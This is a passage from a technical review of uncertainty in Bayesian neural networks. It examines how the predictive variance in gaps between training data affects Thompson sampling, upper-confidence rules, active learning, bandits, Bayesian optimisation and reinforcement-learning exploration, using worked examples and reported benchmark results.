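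Wizgall and colleagues scored 17 methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the test inputs by uncertainty in exactly the right order. Scores for the full sum ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. A variational GP and a network with a GP on distance-preserving features did best. Every method tracked the exact variance better than the sum, so they all tended to miss the error in their own average prediction. Methods had an advantage when the functions came from a prior like their own, but the best and worst methods were the same under all three priors.

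The results also bear on feature collapse. The network constrained to preserve distances in its features scored 0.65, and a similar method without the constraint scored 0.38, but their output layers also differed. In a more controlled comparison, Wizgall and colleagues added the constraint to eight existing network methods. It raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that compute uncertainty from a single network's features, including Laplace, and made no difference for ensembles and dropout. Stronger weight decay, which they tested as a control, produced at most half that gain.

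They then checked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs could replace this kind of test. They trained the methods on white wines and used epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. Most red wines are far from the white ones in their chemical measurements, and the methods ranked much as they had on the main benchmark. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the rankings no longer matched. Ensembles did best, with a score of 0.67 where 0.5 is chance, and the two leading methods from the main benchmark scored 0.53 and 0.55.

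For gaps, the main limitation is again that rank correlation ignores the size of the error bars. The scores also average over all test inputs instead of singling out those with data on either side. Both limitations come from the scoring, not the datasets. Each dataset has a known posterior, so anyone could choose the training rows by the middle-third rule and compute the overconfidence ratio on the held-out rows to find how many times too narrow each method's error bars are in the gap.

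## What the rise is worth when a model chooses what to try next

Error bars matter more when a system uses them to decide what to try next, because its mistakes then also affect the data it learns from. The system must balance exploitation (repeating whatever looks best so far) against exploration (trying options with uncertain outcomes).

Suppose we want the input with the highest output and can choose between −1, 0 and 1. The true output is 0.5 at both ends and 1 in the middle. We use the three-weight network from earlier, with noise variance 0.01, and have observed an output of 0.5 once at each end. Exact inference and mean-field variational inference (MFVI) give the same average predictions, 0.50 at the ends and 0.33 in the middle, so a system that always chooses the input with the highest average prediction never tries the middle.

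An upper-confidence rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to the average prediction μ(x) and picks the input with the highest score:

score(x) = μ(x) + α √Var[f(x) | D]

Thompson sampling instead draws one function from the posterior and picks the input where that function is highest. The table shows what both rules do here with α = 2.

| | Exact inference | MFVI |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-confidence score at −1 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
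| Upper-confidence score at 0 | 1.49 | 0.47 |
| Chance that Thompson sampling picks 0 | 35% | 0.2% |
| The same chance with ten observations at each end | 37% | under one in a trillion |

With exact inference, the upper-confidence rule tries the middle immediately, observes a value near 1 and stays there. Thompson sampling reaches the middle in about three rounds on average. With MFVI, the middle has a lower average and a smaller standard deviation than the ends, so the upper-confidence rule never tries it. Thompson sampling rarely tries it, and does so even less often after more observations at the ends.

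If the true height at 0 were 0.2, the upper-confidence rule with exact inference would still try 0 once, scoring 0.3 less than another trial at the ends would. A rise in variance therefore helps only if gaps contain good outcomes often enough to make up for such losses.

### Choosing what to measure

Active learning uses a model to choose which inputs to label. The simplest rule is to label the input with the highest predictive variance. With MFVI, this rule never picks the middle of the gap in the example, because the variance is lowest there. The rule depends only on how the variances rank, so error bars that are ten times too narrow everywhere don't change its choices. It is therefore a fairly direct test of whether the variance is highest in the right places.

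Foong, Burt and colleagues ran this test on the naval engine data, which has 11,934 rows. They labelled five rows at random and trained a model, then repeatedly added the row with the highest predictive variance and retrained from scratch, until they had added 50 rows. As a control, they trained each model on randomly chosen rows. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would have taken too long to rerun after every choice, so they used the limiting Gaussian process (GP) as the reference for exact inference. The table gives average test errors over 20 repetitions, on a scale where always predicting the mean gives an error of about 1.

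| Model and choice of rows | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP, highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GP, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MFVI, highest variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| MFVI, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Choosing rows by variance cut the GP's error to about a third, but it made the error of the one-layer networks six times larger with MFVI and three times larger with dropout. Both networks did reasonably well on random rows, so the problem was mainly the selection by variance.

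As the networks got deeper, MFVI's error on selected rows fell from 0.94 to 0.31, but its error on random rows doubled. The two errors were equal at four layers partly because the random baseline got worse. Selection clearly helped only with three-layer dropout, where it reduced the error by about 10%.

The rows of the naval dataset form clusters, and the rows in each cluster are about the same distance from the origin. One-layer MFVI selected too many rows from the outer clusters and none from many others, including all those closest to the origin. After 50 choices, it was still most certain about inner clusters it had never sampled and least certain about outer clusters it had sampled heavily. The data are centred, so the inner clusters lie roughly between the others, and a variance that fails to rise between data would produce this pattern. The GP selected rows from every cluster, mostly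 at the corners.

Dropout instead failed because its variance did not fall at clusters it had already sampled, so it kept selecting rows near those already labelled. It sometimes selected rows near the origin, even though its variance is convex. Foong, Burt and colleagues suggest that the variance may be lowest somewhere other than the origin, or that it may form a long valley. Dropout's poor result is therefore weaker evidence about gaps than MFVI's.

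Of these decision studies, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a missing rise in variance. The models shared the same prior and noise level, and the map of selected rows shows where the choices went wrong. But Foong, Burt and colleagues picked this dataset because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the result doesn't establish how common such failures are. The GP also predicts differently from a network with 50 units per layer. Training the mean-field network on the rows the GP selected would show how much of its error of 0.94 comes from the choice of rows.

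### Learning only from the actions taken

In a contextual bandit problem, a system repeatedly sees a context, such as a user's profile, picks one of several actions and learns the reward for that action only. Regret is the reward the system loses compared with always picking the best action. In 2018, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek compared many approximate posteriors on such problems using Thompson sampling. Their test problems are still in use.

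In one of these, the wheel, contexts are uniform over a disk of radius 1. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. The other four give no reward within 0.9 of the centre, but in the outer ring each gives 50 in its own quarter. Only 19% of contexts fall in the ring, so a system that stops exploring early misses most of the reward. The table shows results from *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* over 1,500 rounds and five random seeds. The ε-greedy method usually takes the action with the best average prediction and occasionally a random one.

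| Method | Total regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process | 2,803 | 190 |
| Ensemble with randomised priors | 4,309 | 829 |
| ε-greedy | 6,895 | 1,515 |
| Deep ensemble | 7,990 | 1,690 |
| Last-layer regression | 9,592 | 866 |

Every method gave up less reward than the roughly 14,000 that would be lost by always taking the safe action, so each found some of the large rewards. With only five seeds, the results for ε-greedy and the deep ensemble are too close to separate, so the ensemble's error bars brought no measurable benefit over ε-greedy's random actions.

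In the wheel bandit, the large rewards lie in a ring around the region where most contexts fall, so it tests exploration at the edge of the data rather than in a gap. A method could therefore do well on it without in-between uncertainty. Putting the large rewards in a central region where few contexts fall would test in-between uncertainty more directly.

The Dirichlet-process method also started from invented rewards that averaged 1 for every action, the same as the safe reward. Untried actions therefore looked about as good on average as the safe one, which encourages exploration regardless of the variance.

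Duran-Martin and colleagues tested HiLoFi, their method for updating a network after each observation, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. In one version of the task, the system classified each image and then saw the correct digit. They found no clear difference between the methods and concluded that this version does not require a model of uncertainty.

In the other version, the system learned only whether its guess was right. HiLoFi and two variants whose covariances take less computation earned the most reward over ten runs, ahead of last-layer Laplace and networks that chose a random digit 5% of the time. Uncertainty matters more here because a wrong guess rules out only one of ten digits, whereas in the first version the system learns the correct digit whatever it guesses.

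With full feedback, the methods were about equally accurate, so the difference in reward probably comes from how they explored. But random guessing does worse partly because it never stops. A system that is right 95% of the time loses about 4% of its reward by guessing at random in one round out of twenty. The test also doesn't leave out any region of images, so we can learn little from it about gaps in the data.

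A third test used records from a real video service. The system recommended videos and earned more reward the longer users watched. HiLoFi had the highest average daily reward and the second-lowest running time. Viewing habits in these data change over time, and HiLoFi can let its weights drift to follow them, so its advantage may come from adapting to new habits as much as from exploring well.

### Searching for a maximum

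Bayesian optimisation searches for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or other resources to evaluate. A model that needs fewer resources, called the surrogate, predicts the function from the evaluations so far, and a rule such as Thompson sampling picks the next input. The search over −1, 0 and 1 was a very small example of this.

Duran-Martin and colleagues compared surrogates on standard test functions: Ackley in 2, 5, 10 and 50 dimensions, Branin in 2, Hartmann in 6, and functions drawn from random neural networks in 50 and 200. HiLoFi found better values in less time than all but two competitors. The variational last layer of Harrison and colleagues found better values than HiLoFi but took longer, and a variant of HiLoFi with a single low-rank covariance was faster but found worse values.

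These results are weak evidence against GPs. To save computation, Duran-Martin and colleagues fixed the GP's length scale at 0.1, with every input scaled to between 0 and 1, and let it use only 20 points at a time. They acknowledge that GPs do better when their settings are tuned during the search, citing *Vanilla Bayesian optimization performs great in high dimensions* (Hvarfner et al., 2024).

The fixed length scale also shows that a large rise in variance can be useless. Two random points in 50 dimensions are about 2.9 apart, or 29 length scales, so the GP treats their outputs as unrelated. Almost everywhere it has no observations, including in every gap, its variance and average prediction are both close to the prior's, so the search is nearly random. A useful surrogate has to be uncertain in gaps and still use the surrounding data to predict which gaps are promising.

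The variational last layer's success points the same way, since it found better values than HiLoFi without any uncertainty in its hidden layers.

A search can also do well with a variance that cannot rise between evaluated points. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MASPOB*, choose prompts for groups of cooperating language models. They turn each combination of prompts into a vector φ, predict its score with a neural network and add an upper-confidence bonus proportional to

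√(φᵀ M⁻¹ φ), where M = λI + Σ φₙφₙᵀ

The sum runs over the combinations evaluated so far, and λ is a small constant that makes M invertible. This expression is the standard deviation from linear regression on φ, up to a constant factor, so it cannot rise between evaluated combinations. The method still improved on a simple baseline by 12% on average over six benchmarks in question answering, coding and mathematics. The possible prompts form a finite list, and few combinations may lie between evaluated ones, so the lack of a rise between them may rarely have mattered.

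### Twenty correct moves in a row

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects which situations come next, so a system may have to explore for many steps before it sees any reward. DeepSea tests this kind of exploration on a square grid. The system starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, moving either left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01 divided by the size of the grid. The only positive reward, worth 1, is in the bottom right corner, and the system reaches it only by moving right every time. The action that moves it right varies at random from row to row, so the system cannot succeed by repeating one action.

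With 20 rows, random moves reach the reward about once in a million episodes. Thompson sampling can reach it much more often by drawing one value function (an estimate of the future reward of each action in each state) and following it for a whole episode. If the drawn function assigns high values along the path to the corner, the system follows that path to the end instead of changing course at each step.

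Vashishtha found that the Dirichlet-process method solved the 20-row version in all ten runs, after 602 episodes on average. An ensemble with randomised priors needed 5,210 episodes and 20 times as much memory. Three methods never found the reward in 10,000 episodes: last-layer regression, ordinary Q-learning (which explores with random actions), and the Dirichlet-process method without its invented observations. With 50 rows and a larger network, the Dirichlet-process method took 1,925 episodes.

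DeepSea tests uncertainty about unvisited states, but none of these states lies in a gap between visited ones. The network's input has one entry per grid square, set to 1 for the current square and 0 for the rest, so all squares are equally far apart. Success or failure on DeepSea therefore does not show whether a model's variance rises between observations.

Vashishtha's experiments with different invented rewards also show that variance alone is not enough. The table gives results for the 20-row grid.

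| Distribution of invented rewards | Mean | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | Solved in every run |
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | 1 | Never solved |
| Highest of ten standard Gaussian draws | 1.54 | 0.34 | Solved in every run |

The distribution that failed had twelve times the variance of the uniform one. The two successful distributions both have a positive mean, which makes unvisited states look worth the penalties for reaching them. Vashishtha explains that random variation around zero cannot sustain 20 consecutive moves that each carry a small penalty.

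On easier tasks, a mean of zero can be enough. In RiverSwim, a chain of six states with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other, the standard Gaussian led to success in every run, after 27 episodes on average. Ordinary Q-learning took 44 episodes, so exploring with random actions was also enough. On another chain task, the Dirichlet-process method had less than a quarter of the regret of randomised priors, but its invented rewards already favoured the correct action, averaging 1 for that action and 0 for the wrong one.

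### How predictions vary together

A model can have the right variance at every input and still choose badly, because a decision compares predictions at several inputs. Suppose one option has a known value of 0.5, and ten others lie close together in a gap, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. If the ten values are almost perfectly correlated, Thompson sampling picks one of them in about 16% of rounds. If it instead draws each value independently, with the same variances, at least one of the ten exceeds 0.5 in about 82% of rounds, so it explores the gap about five times as often.

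Too much correlation causes the opposite problem. In the two-layer mean-field construction described earlier, a single random number moves the function in every gap at once. If the variance is 0.25 in each of two gaps, one observation in the first gap with noise variance 0.01 reduces the variance in the second to about 0.01. A system would then neglect the second gap without having sampled it.

In the three-weight example, dependence also determines whether a trial in the gap seems worthwhile. Under the exact posterior, the average prediction at 0 is about 0.17 lower than at the ends, so trying 0 lowers that round's expected reward by the same amount. What we learn from the trial raises the reward in every later round by about 0.15 on average, so trying 0 increases the expected total if at least two more rounds follow.

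If the three weights b, w₁ and w₂ are independent, the same calculation gives a value of zero. The heights at −1, 0 and 1 are b + w₂, b and b + w₁, so a measurement at 0 provides information only about b. It moves all three predictions by the same amount and cannot change which is highest. Multiplying all the variances by a constant would still leave the value at zero.

Good predictions at single inputs are not enough for many sequential decisions, according to work by Osband, Wen and coworkers cited in *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025). Systems tend to decide better when they have better joint predictions, which describe several outcomes together.

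Muhammad and Lahlou applied the idea to generative flow networks, which build objects step by step and are trained to produce each one with probability proportional to its reward. They added an epinet, described earlier, and tested it on grids with four separate regions of high reward. On an 8 × 8 grid, two versions of the epinet came closer to the target distribution than ordinary training or Thompson sampling with several output layers did.

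On a 16 × 16 grid with a limited number of trials, only one version of the epinet found all four regions. The other ended about as far from the target distribution as ordinary training did, even though both versions were designed to make joint predictions. The experiments measured how closely each network matched the target distribution, so they do not show that better joint predictions were the reason one version explored better.

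### How small errors can stop exploration

An approximation can be very close to the exact posterior and still make Thompson sampling fail. Suppose a system has a familiar action and one in a gap, and the gap action has a 1% chance of being better under the exact posterior. Thompson sampling then tries it about once in 100 rounds. If an approximation removes that 1% and rescales the rest, its KL divergence to the exact posterior is only about 0.01, but the system never tries the gap action and never gets the data that would correct the mistake. If the gap action is better, the system loses reward in every round.

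In 2019, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke proved a general version of this result. Even a small, constant error in the posterior can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Depending on how the error is measured, this can happen through too little exploration or too much. They also showed that when the approximation leads to too little exploration, forcing a small amount more can sometimes fix the problem.

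The three-weight example shows why random exploration can be enough. If the system picks one of the three inputs at random in 5% of rounds, it reaches the middle after about 60 rounds on average, compared with three for Thompson sampling under the exact posterior. MFVI has the correct average predictions in this network, so after one observation near 1 the system usually chooses the middle. If it has thousands of rounds and only a few options, the delay barely reduces its total reward. In DeepSea, where only one in a million sequences of moves leads to the reward, random exploration would take far too long.

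The measure of error also matters for training. Variational inference minimises the KL divergence in the direction used above, which rises only slightly when the approximation leaves out an unlikely but important possibility. Log loss on real outcomes, by contrast, is very large when something happens that a model had almost ruled out.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, build a method on this kind of loss. They train a model on past tasks to predict sequences of outcomes. In a new task, the model fills in every outcome the system has not observed, including those of actions it did not take. Each completed dataset serves as one draw from the posterior. The system fits a decision rule to the completed data, uses it to choose an action, and repeats the process in the next round.

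If the model's predictions are perfect, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average regret per round is at most

√(K · H / 2T)

Here K is the number of actions, T the number of rounds, and H the entropy of the best decisions, which measures how uncertain they are at the start. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a news site has ten articles, one of which is best for every reader, and each is equally likely to be the best. Then H is 2.3, and the average regret over 1,000 readers is at most 0.11. If the text of the articles narrows the choice to two, the limit falls to 0.06.

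For a model with imperfect predictions, their bound depends on the model only through its loss at predicting sequences, which a developer can measure before using the model. This loss is more directly linked to decisions than the variance at single inputs, because predicting a sequence requires the predicted outcomes to be consistent with each other. The bound holds on average over tasks like those in the training data, so it may not help with a kind of gap that was rare in that data.

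### Changing only the variance in the gap

To isolate the value of the rise, we need to compare two systems with the same predictive means, selection rule and candidate points, whose variances differ only inside gaps. This is easy to do with a GP and an upper-confidence rule. One system uses the GP's exact variance, and the other caps the variance in each gap at the larger of its values at the two edges.

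In the three-weight example, the cap lowers the score at 0 from 1.49 to 0.53. The ends still score 0.70, so the system with the cap never finds the peak. Repeating the comparison on many functions drawn from the prior would also count the cases with no peak in the gap, where the rise only wastes a trial. The difference in average reward would be the value of the rise for that prior, rule and number of rounds. The comparison needs more care with Thompson sampling, because changing the variance in a gap also changes the covariance between values there and values elsewhere.
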